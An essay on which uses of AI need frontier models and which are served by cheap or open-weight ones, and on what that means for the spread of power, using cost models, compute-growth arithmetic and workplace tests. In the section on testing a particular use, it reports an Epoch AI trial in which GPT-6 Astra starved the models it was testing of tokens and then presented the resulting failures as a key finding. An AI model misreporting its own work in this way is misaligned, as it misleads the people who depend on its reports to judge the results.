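# When adequate AI is enough: which kinds of influence depend on the best models and which do not

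## What does "good enough" AI mean, and how could it affect who holds power?

An AI model is good enough for a purpose when a better model would add little to the result. Having the best model is an advantage for some uses of AI but not for others. People who discuss AI and power often assume that it is an advantage in general, which suggests that power will collect in a few hands, since only a few companies build the best models.

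The European Union's Europe Media Monitor follows more than 20,000 websites and processes about 500,000 pages a day in 80 languages, according to the Joint Research Centre's *About EMM*. It supplies European bodies with information on disasters, health threats and other subjects. An official who wants to know whether a provincial newspaper has reported an outbreak needs the disease, the place and the number of cases. A clumsy translation that gets those right is enough for her, and a more graceful one from a newer model would be no more useful. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) similarly describes raw machine translation as a way to get "the general idea of a document" or a starting point for a human translator, and puts the volume at about 2 million pages a day.

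Amadeo Alentorn heads a team at the fund manager Jupiter Asset Management that picks shares by computer model. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, he says that AI tools have let more people set up simple models, but that staying at the cutting edge still takes huge investments "because it's simply an arms race". A forecast of tomorrow's share price earns money only until other people trade on the same forecast. If every firm gets the same better model on the same day, none gains an advantage. If one firm gets it a month early, that month may be very profitable, even if the same improvement is worthless to the official. Firms spend accordingly, and McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes them competing over who has the most computing power and training their own language models.

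### Frontier, commodity and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The term has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several definitions, some based on comparison with today's best models, others on danger to public safety or the computing power used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "particularly capable general-purpose AI". If the definition depends on comparison with the best models, a model can stop being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could do when it was released. As the best models improve, they increasingly exceed what a fixed task, such as spotting the outbreak in the newspaper, requires.

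Commodity AI is AI of a given quality that several suppliers offer cheaply, or that anyone can download and run. The term comes from goods like corn and crude oil, where one unit is as good as another and sells for the same price. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) applied it to frontier models and concluded that they were not yet commodities, but might become so if no firm could keep a performance lead. The term is more useful when it describes a level of quality, because the newest models can stay scarce and expensive while models as good as those of a year or two ago are cheap and widely available.

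The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Customers can lose access to a closed model, however. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of Fable 5 on 1 July.

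Such an order cannot reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that nearly every state other than the United States and China gets its frontier capability through programming interfaces and cloud services, and so depends on the decisions of foreign firms and governments. A ministry that uses a downloaded model for translation escapes that dependence only for translation.

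### Three ways that value can depend on quality

If we plot a model's usefulness for one particular purpose against its quality, the line can take at least three shapes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), a paper on what happens as AI gets cheaper to train, includes all three.

For many purposes, a model's value jumps once its quality reaches a minimum threshold, then flattens at a higher level, the ceiling. Below the threshold, the model is useless. For example, a language model that can barely produce coherent sentences cannot power a chatbot. Above the ceiling, a better model adds little. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. Sometimes the ceiling is technical, because the model has extracted everything relevant from its training data. Probably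 more often it is practical, because the model keeps improving in ways the user does not need. An application that responds to a fixed set of spoken commands, for instance, gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. A task is threshold-limited when its ceiling is low enough for commodity AI to reach.

A developer with a lead benefits from such a task at first, while no other model clears the threshold, but then loses that advantage. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect makes any given level of quality cheaper to reach, which lets followers in. The performance effect increases the quality that any given budget can buy, which normally helps the leader advance further. At a ceiling, extra quality is worth nothing, so the performance effect stops helping the leader while the access effect still helps everyone else. The leader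 may still keep its customers, because people who already work in its search engine and office software may not find an equally good model worth the trouble of switching.

For other tasks, value keeps rising with quality, at least as far as anyone has seen. A better research model solves problems that the last one could not. Followers gain too, because in time they will have what the leader has today, but by then the leader will have something better, and its lead is worth something for as long as it lasts. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) connect this to who holds power. They expect the top level of a capability to stay with a few wealthy actors if the capability has no upper bound in the terms that people care about, and to reach the many if it has one. They give software engineering, synthetic biology and persuasive rhetoric as examples of capabilities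 for which it matters whether such a bound exists.

In a positional task, the reward goes to whoever outperforms their rivals, so no fixed level of quality is enough. Trading is a clear example. Pilz and colleagues add litigation, where each side aims to defeat the other's argument, and entertainment, where competitors compete for a fixed amount of attention. In these tasks, a small lead can bring most of the reward, and a follower can still lose even if it improves every year and surpasses what the leader had two years ago.

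How much a better model helps depends on the specific use, which can vary widely within a broad category like "legal work" or "translation". In Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar says, "You don't need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." The appeal has to state the facts and cite the right rule, and more capability than that adds little. In a lawsuit between two large companies, which is also legal work, each side wants a better argument than the other side has.

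Ceilings also depend on price. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, borrows a story about the Boeing 747, which Boeing developed as a sideline while it focused on a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Passengers would presumably be glad to cross the Atlantic in half the time, but not at the price of a supersonic flight. Raffel suspects that language models may go the same way, since the cost of training at the frontier grows roughly fivefold a year and a request for a taco recipe does not need a model that can settle open problems in mathematics. The argument is persuasive for recipes but is weak evidence about uses whose value keeps rising, where a buyer may find even a very expensive improvement worth paying for.

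Someone who tests a cheap model on a few easy examples will put a task's ceiling too low, and may call the task threshold-limited too quickly, because reliability is part of quality. Max Weinbach, an analyst whom Fast Company Middle East also quotes, grants that small models handle narrow jobs but says they break down on demanding ones, such as work that an AI agent must complete largely unsupervised. He adds that people will pay $20 a month for an answer that is almost sure to be right the first time, even if a nearly free model would get it right within six attempts. People may also think of a harder task as soon as they hit the ceiling on one, and Azhar himself expects cheap AI to create habits that end in demand for things only the frontier can do.

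### What influence means

Influence is the ability to change what others believe, do, or are able to do. It comes from several sources, and AI affects each one differently.

Persuasion changes beliefs through communication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts appeals to emotion and authority as persuasion, along with rational argument, and reserves "manipulation" for influence over people who are not fully aware of it. Coercion works through force or the threat of it. Economic leverage comes from having something that others need and being able to withhold it. Coercion and economic leverage can work without changing beliefs, as the June order against Anthropic shows. A government coerced one company, and customers around the world lost a tool, whatever any of them believed about the reasons.

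Knowledge of others is less visible because it changes nothing by itself, but makes the other sources work better. A government can arrest a strike's organisers, bribe them or answer their complaints with precision only if it knows who they are. Much of the AI that states now build is meant to provide this kind of knowledge. For example, MLex's *Japan's defense ministry expands AI use to counter foreign disinformation* (2026) describes how the ministry is developing AI to automatically collect and analyse large volumes of public and social-media information, so that it can respond quickly to foreign influence campaigns.

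### The argument, and where it can fail

The case for thinking that ordinary AI spreads power is short:

1. Some influence rests on tasks with a ceiling that AI can reach.
2. The quality that those tasks need becomes cheap.
3. So the influence that rests on them becomes available to more actors.

There is good evidence that capable models become cheap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group, measured an average lag of four months since January. Cheap models also seem most likely to take hold in the tasks in question. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts a growing share for open models in repetitive automation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among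 the benefits of open-weight models, alongside a long discussion of their risks. Kannegieter notes that a developer's rules against misuse bind only the people who use its models, so they restrain much less when a similar model is available elsewhere.

The argument can fail if opponents raise the quality that a task needs. Pilz and colleagues mention content filters as a case with a practical ceiling, since even a weak language model may catch most harmful phrases. That holds as long as the people writing harmful messages keep using the same phrases. Once they start testing their wording against the filter, a filter that used to be adequate misses some messages, and the task begins to look positional. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a more severe case in computer security, where a state loses access to frontier models for its own defence while attackers keep capability close to the frontier.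 The state then can't rely on tools that would have been adequate against the attackers of a year ago.

Cheap AI can also fail to spread power when something other than the model is scarce. An actor may need data, an audience, staff, legal permission or other things before the model is of any use, and economists call these complementary assets. Hedgeweek's account of trading cites JP Morgan Asset Management's view that AI-assisted coding and rented computing power have lowered the barriers for newcomers. Alentorn replies, in effect, that those were never the barriers that mattered. Jupiter has collected live market data for 20 years, including a record of what its own trades cost, which no newcomer can buy, and it pays for its infrastructure out of a $30 billion business. A cheap model does not remove these advantages, and it may even help Jupiter more than a newcomer, who has less to combine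 it with. Trading is therefore about the worst place to look for power spreading through cheap AI, because rivals keep raising the standard and the complementary assets stay scarce.

Some writers think the argument focuses on the wrong tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. If growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when everyone is on the same growth path. Cheap AI for threshold-limited tasks, such as translation, could still spread to every ministry and newspaper in the world while military strength, for example, became concentrated in one place. The disagreement is about how much of the power that matters depends on each kind of task, and it has to be worked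 out task by task.

### Who the new actors are

Good enough AI gives more actors capabilities they lacked before, which sometimes helps the weak. For example, a small newspaper that could never afford translators can now read foreign court records. But these actors also include governments that wanted to watch their citizens and could not afford to.

To follow everything its minorities wrote and said, a state once needed a large staff who knew their languages. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that Beijing is developing systems based on large language models to analyse public opinion in Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, across text, video and audio. According to Turkistan Times, the institute added that China could export such models to countries in its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, though it had not observed this happening. A government that bought one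 would need neither a frontier laboratory nor many linguists, and the lack of these may have been the main obstacle for poor governments with restless minorities.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access to AI nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest the decisions that affect them. For example, countries with and without independent courts can download the same model, but people may be less able to contest how it is used where the courts are not independent.

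## How can we tell when a better model would add little?

Suppose two software engineers use AI to write code. One gives the model a few hours' worth of work at a time, checks each piece, and wants as few faulty pieces as possible. As AI improves, she will notice less and less difference between the best model and a cheap one, because the number of faulty pieces can't fall below zero. The other engineer wants to check less often, so he hands over the longest job that the model can finish with a tolerable chance of success, and he will always benefit from a model that can finish longer jobs.

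Fogelson and colleagues use a similar pair of engineers to explain why the same ability can seem to spread or concentrate depending on what we measure. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between large and small spenders on AI closes in the long run, and "mighty" if it persists. The words come from an earlier paper by Gundlach and others at MIT, who argued that "meek" models, trained on a small fixed budget, will approach the performance of the best models.

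### When the gap closes

Each year, better chips multiply what a developer gets for the same money by about 1.36, and better training methods multiply it by about 2.8, according to Fogelson and colleagues. A developer on a fixed budget therefore gets about 3.8 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well the developer can use it) every year. A frontier developer gets the same gains and also triples its spending, so its effective compute grows by a factor of about 11.4 each year. If both start level, the frontier developer has about 59,000 times as much as the other after ten years.

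Write P(C) for performance at effective compute C, and let both developers start at C₀. If the small spender's compute grows by a factor a each year and the large spender's by a larger factor b, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

The measure is meek if this gap tends to zero as t grows, for every starting point and every pair of growth factors above one. Otherwise it is mighty, so a measure can be mighty even if the gap stays constant. The definition also assumes that performance changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. The second assumption is reasonable because a developer whose bigger model turns out worse can keep using the old one.

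Every measure with an upper bound is meek. Performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass the bound, so it must approach some highest level. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach the same level and the gap in their performance disappears, even though one has 59,000 times as much compute. This covers any test with scores from 0 to 100%.

Measures without an upper bound are nearly all mighty. The dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only a fixed amount each time a developer squares its compute, for example from 10²⁴ operations to 10⁴⁸. If compute multiplies by a fixed factor each year, its logarithm rises at a steady rate. With the growth rates above, the frontier developer's logarithm rises about 1.8 times as fast as the small spender's, so in the long run it is about 1.8 times as large. Taking the logarithm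 again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so on a measure that grows in step with log log C, the gap settles at a fixed size. On an unbounded measure that grows more slowly, the gap closes, provided the growth is reasonably regular. It is hard to think of a useful ability that improves forever but more slowly than log log C, so in practice we can usually ask only whether the measure has a maximum.

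The gap can take many years to close, however, and on a bounded measure it widens before it narrows. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, using stylised growth rates and a starting point in early 2023. With the constants they publish, the frontier developer's lead peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and is still about 8 points in 2033. An actor that needs the task done in 2028 will not care much that the gap closes eventually. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that better methods reach every developer. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, the gap closes more slowly, though it still closes unless the small spender stops improving.

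### One skill, two measures

As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake grows without limit. Suppose a job has n steps, each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a chance of at least q, the job can have at most ln(q)/ln(1 − ε) steps, which is about −ln(q)/ε when mistakes are rare.

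A model that makes mistakes in 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. A model that makes them in 0.1% of steps has the same chance of completing about 693. Its accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher, at 99.9% rather than 99%, but it can do jobs ten times as long. If the user needs a 99% chance that the whole job succeeds, the first model can handle only one step and the second 10.

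In real work, success often falls more slowly with the length of the job than it does in this chain. In the chain, a model that completed 60% of jobs of a certain length would complete only 0.6% of jobs ten times as long. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 language models to about 12,000 examples of text-based work. The raters judged 60% of the answers usable without edits, and a tenfold increase in the time a person would need lowered that share by only about 6.6 percentage points.

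Most long office tasks probably don't require every step to succeed. A report that takes a day to write has more paragraphs than a memo, but a weak paragraph doesn't ruin the others. Raters may also miss more mistakes in longer documents, which would make the decline look gentler than it is. Earlier studies, mainly of coding and other tasks with a definite right answer, did find a steep decline. So the number of steps a model can complete reliably may be the right measure for an agent that works alone on a large program, but not for much ordinary paperwork.

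Extra reliability takes a lot of resources in either case. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fogelson and colleagues start from the model's loss, L, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The model gets one token right with probability e^(−L), so it gets an answer of T tokens entirely right with probability e^(−LT). When L is small, the chance of a mistake is about L × T, so a developer must halve the loss to halve that chance.

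Loss falls slowly as compute (C) rises. It is proportional to C^(−α), where α is small, so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Standard estimates imply a factor of roughly 90, or an α of about 0.15. Halving mistakes twice takes about 8,100 times as much compute. With the growth rates above, a frontier developer gains a factor of 90 in a little under two years, while a developer on a fixed budget needs about three and a half. This simplified model treats tokens as independent and leaves out other ways to reduce mistakes, such as letting the model reason for longer. Still, the pace it predicts is similar to what Mertens and colleagues measured, with failure rates halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

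We can also count improvement in halvings of the error, or in "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%). Each 90-fold increase in compute then brings the same gain, with no maximum, so the measure is mighty, even though the models and their answers are the same as before. To judge a claim that the gap between American and Chinese AI is widening or narrowing, a reader needs to know which kind of measure it uses and whether that measure matches what people want from the models.

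### What a mistake costs

Suppose a company uses AI to read the supplier's name on each incoming invoice. If the company uses the name only to file the invoice, a mistake costs perhaps $5, because a clerk spends ten minutes finding and refiling it. A better model that cuts mistakes from 2% to 1% prevents one mistake per hundred invoices, which saves 5 cents an invoice. If the company also uses the name to decide whom to pay, a mistake might cost $5,000, and the same improvement saves $50 an invoice.

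We can compare these savings with the price of a good model. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Each invoice therefore costs 8 cents if the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000. If the cheaper model is free, the archive loses 3 cents per invoice by switching to the better one, while the payments department saves several hundred times what it spends.

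For the archive, eliminating the original 2% of mistakes would save only 10 cents an invoice, so the company should never pay more than that for extra accuracy there. Halving the error rate saves 5 cents the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third, but each halving requires the developer to increase training compute another 90-fold. As long as the cost of a mistake stays the same, each additional nine of reliability saves the user less than the one before, even though reliability can keep improving indefinitely.

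The ceiling therefore depends on the purpose rather than the task. Commodity AI may read names on invoices well enough for an archive years before it reads them well enough for payments.

### Testing a particular use

A product can become better than its buyers need. Clayton Christensen called this performance oversupply in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In one of his main cases, 5.25-inch disk drives held more data by the late 1980s than most desktop computers required. Computer makers then moved to 3.5-inch drives, which held less and cost more per megabyte but took up less space. Christensen concluded that once products do enough, buyers choose first by reliability, then by convenience, and finally by price.

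Buyers of AI have begun to make similar choices. Anthropic charges double for a version of Fable 5.2 that gives the same answers but runs 2.5 times as fast. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that people now feel they mostly have enough artificial intelligence and "could go for some artificial wisdom". He complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is only partly oversupply, because a model that misunderstands the request fails at the task. These users have more problem-solving ability than they need, but they still need a model that better understands their requests.

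A blind comparison is the simplest way to find out whether a better model would add much to a particular use. Users get answers from two models without knowing which is which, and if they choose the better model only about half the time, they don't notice its extra quality. The comparison has to use their own work, because a difference that is obvious on an olympiad problem may disappear on a meeting summary. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* similarly recommends picking tasks that people do regularly, trying AI on them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. A blind comparison can still miss serious flaws, because users can't tell whether a date is false just by reading a fluent summary.

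What people pay is better evidence than what they say they prefer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. In an earlier article, *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from sectors where frontier models bring high returns. If they are right to leave out government, a public office may lose less by using an ordinary model than a chip designer would.

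However, whether people pay for the best model can be a misleading sign of whether they need it. Many people have subscriptions that let them use the best model up to a limit at no extra cost, so they may use it even for recipes. A small charity may need the best model for a lawsuit but be unable to afford it.

How much a mistake matters depends heavily on whether a person can check the result. Raffel retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model built a whole system for running the app and taking screenshots, and then changed two lines of code. Anyone could have seen on the screen whether the fix worked. When checking is this easy, a wrong answer only means trying again, so a weaker model will often do.

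Other mistakes are much harder to see. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it, and someone had to look at how the experiment was set up to catch the mistake. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, a weaker model saves very little.

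The last test is whether the result depends on how good a rival's model is. If it does, the task is at least partly positional, and a model that passes every other test today may become inadequate when the rival upgrades.

When these tests disagree, the cost of mistakes should usually count for more than users' impressions. If an undetected mistake costs $5,000, a company has good reason to buy the more accurate of two models even if users can't tell them apart.

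### Have many uses already reached "good enough"?

Where language models are already quite helpful, Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from more capability. He suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have handled Willison's bug better than Fable did, and that the extra capability mainly lets users be lazy. He also cites reports that recent open-weight models, with good supporting software, are nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models of late 2025 and run on modest consumer hardware. If those reports are right, anyone with a decent computer can have an adequate coding assistant.

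In contrast, leading models fell short in Epoch AI's own test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

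Newer models still fell short in November, when Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, yet Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra only 65%. A buyer who trusted the index would have considered the two interchangeable and might have gotten much worse work.

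A general index can hide differences like this because it averages over abilities a given user may not need. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the index down by subject when the model came out. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

A gap of 17 points also suggests that Epoch's work is well below its ceiling, since good models should score about the same near a ceiling. Similar scores don't prove that models are near a ceiling, because models can also tie when all of them are far too weak. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, and its scores are low and far apart. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result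 rose from 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. The next model, Opus 4.8, completed 8.3%, about half as many. A better model clearly adds something for a client who wants an architectural drawing or an edited video.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they look at different work. Raffel picks recipes and small bugs, while Epoch removes tasks from its test once AI can do them. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI will keep failing on any test run this way, however many tasks it has taken over. GDPx is also deliberately hard, and its best score in November was 19.3%. We can't infer from any of this what share of all work has reached its ceiling.

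Mertens and colleagues come closer to an answer, since their tasks cover nearly the whole range of American occupations. Workers rated 60% of the answers as at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% as at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% as better. A manager who needs only the minimum can use more than twice as many answers as one who needs superior work. These figures pool 41 models of different ages and sizes, and the frontier models of late 2025 already did better. However, the researchers included only tasks where GPT-4 estimated AI could save at least 10% of the time, so the results don't cover the tasks they screened out.

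They also found that larger models had a bigger advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long tasks, but newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. If this pattern holds, a small organisation that can't afford the largest model may lose less on long documents than it expects, and moving to a newer model improves its results on tasks of every length.

Raffel's view therefore seems right for many small uses, especially where a person can see whether the result is correct. It is less convincing for complete pieces of professional work, and least convincing for the ordinary models that matter most to the spread of power. In Epoch's October test, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, the kind of work on which closed frontier models did best.

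### When people start asking for more

Even if a better model would add little to a current use, cheap, good AI may change what people want. Mowshowitz expects that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". He recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, including "the kind of task that raises your ambitions". In Christensen's account, buyers' needs also grow, but usually more slowly than the technology improves, so products overtake them.

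AI may not follow that pattern, because a user can quickly change what she asks for. Once nearly every piece of code comes back correct, the engineer who checks each piece is likely to get tired of checking and hand over longer jobs. She then cares about how many steps the model can do without a mistake. The model is as accurate on the old pieces as before, and the gap between models closes on that measure, but it persists on the number of steps because that number has no maximum.

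Volume can have a similar effect. If an office uses AI to summarise 100 letters a day and 2% of the summaries contain mistakes, it gets two bad summaries a day, and the people who handle the letters will probably notice them. If summaries become so cheap that the office processes 100,000 letters a day, it gets 2,000 bad summaries, and nobody reads most of the letters. Mistakes then do more damage because most go uncorrected, so a model that was good enough when people read the letters may no longer be good enough.

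Fogelson and colleagues give a related example. The share of cases in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, and developers may push it down. But more capable models can do more harm each time they misbehave, so expected harm can grow even while the share falls.

Who holds power depends partly on whether the new demand replaces the old one or adds to it. A health official who can read every provincial newspaper may soon want to know where an outbreak will spread next, and a better model might well forecast that more accurately. Without it, she can still use the cheap model to read the newspapers and learn about the outbreak. The engineer's employer, by contrast, may dismiss the people who used to check the code, and then it can't easily go back to a model that needs checking.

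## How quickly does a capability become cheap and widely available?

Training a model to correctly label 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. In a 2023 paper, Pilz and colleagues examined how such price drops affect the balance between rich and poor developers. They adapted a 2020 model by Tucker and others about AI that needs less data.

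Better chips give a developer more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the resulting performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which lowers the i needed for a fixed p (the access effect) and raises the p that a fixed i buys (the performance effect).

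### One capability, three budgets

Pilz and colleagues describe how three actors reach an unspecified "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. For example, X might be accurate transcription of phone calls. A large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier reaches it first and has no competition for a while. Later, a company with a moderate budget can train a model that does it too, and eventually an academic or a hobbyist can.

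By then, all three transcribe calls equally well, because transcription can only get so good, but the large investor may have moved on to a more valuable Capability Y that the other two lack.

This story makes three assumptions that don't hold in practice: that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, and that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that improvements at the frontier now spread mainly when employees change companies. All of this favours the leader, but the hobbyist rarely needs to train anything, because she can rent or download a model that somebody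 else paid for.

### When the leader's advantage peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, let the leader's spending grow and ask how long its advantage over a fixed budget can last. Like Fogelson and colleagues, they measure performance by loss (lower is better), but their formula adds a part, L₀, that no amount of compute can remove:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀.

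L₀ is above zero because nobody can predict human writing perfectly, and α is 0.155.

Their yearly growth factors are also similar: 1.4 for chips, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.57 for the leader's spending. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year on a fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

A(3.9ᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗC₀)^(−α).

The gap is zero at the start and grows as the leader pulls ahead. But the leader is also using up its room for improvement, because its loss can't fall below L₀. Eventually it has so little left to gain that the follower, who still has plenty, improves faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time when the gap is largest:

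t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (α ln 3.57),

which is about 3.3 years. The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, but it does determine when the clock starts, because t counts from the year when that budget could still buy the best model in the world. For a $1,000 budget that was 2017, so the leader's advantage over it peaked around 2020. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the advantage over a budget of that size peaked a few years later.

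With these values, the gap peaks at about 24% of the removable loss that both developers started with, then closes slowly. It is still 10% after ten years and falls to 1.4% after twenty. The timing also depends heavily on α. An older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to nine or ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the time before convergence a "governance window", when a few large developers are easier to regulate, but warn that small groups can also accumulate power during it.

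People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from falling prices that the size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year. A model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute, so a user on a fixed budget can soon run the largest model available.

### Doubts about the theory

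The gap in loss closes because both developers are approaching the same target, the patterns in human text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as a working program or a won game, so the model can learn skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning. They write that in competitive games, a player whose compute grows exponentially might keep pulling ahead, because a small difference in skill can decide most matches. They add that the advantage may shrink again as both players approach perfect play. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this uncertainty is a serious weakness in the theory. The theory is more convincing for tasks such as translation or summarising, where the model mostly has to write what a competent person would.

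Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on a test called MMLU-Pro converged quickly. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or even growing. They call the evidence inconclusive, though it fits their prediction that users catch up sooner than developers.

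### How far behind the open models are

The lag between a closed model and an equally good open-weight one is easier to measure, and it matters more for most users. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December 2026 is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier. A government or company that refuses to use Chinese models therefore waits about twice as long.

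Other estimates are closer to six months. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an investor's paper from August, put the leading open model of the time, GLM 5.2, roughly where OpenAI's GPT 5.2 had been six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a similar lag in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders compete and a few months can matter a great deal.

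All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of open-weight models, given how badly such models did on Epoch's real-work tasks. If the frontier advances faster, the gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Neither problem matters for a threshold-limited task once an open-weight model reaches the ceiling.

### What the same quality costs

The price of a given level of quality has fallen rapidly. Watkins (2026) reports in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021 and that equally good models cost six cents three years later, an average fall of tenfold a year. Watkins also cites Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks, in which the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

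Suppose an organisation wants to process 500,000 web pages a day, about as many as the Europe Media Monitor does, and each page takes 1,000 tokens. At $60 per million tokens, it would pay $30,000 a day, which only a large institution could afford. At six cents per million, it would pay $30 a day, which even a student newspaper could afford.

The price of the best model hasn't fallen in the same way. OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model also cost $60 per million tokens when it came out. Newer uses also consume far more tokens, because an agent plans, checks its work and rereads everything at each step. In Watkins's example, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but the job grows from one unit to 50, so the bill rises to $5. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent. Users get nearly the whole saving if they keep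 doing the same task at the same quality, but their bills may never fall if they keep moving to harder tasks.

### What it takes to run a model locally

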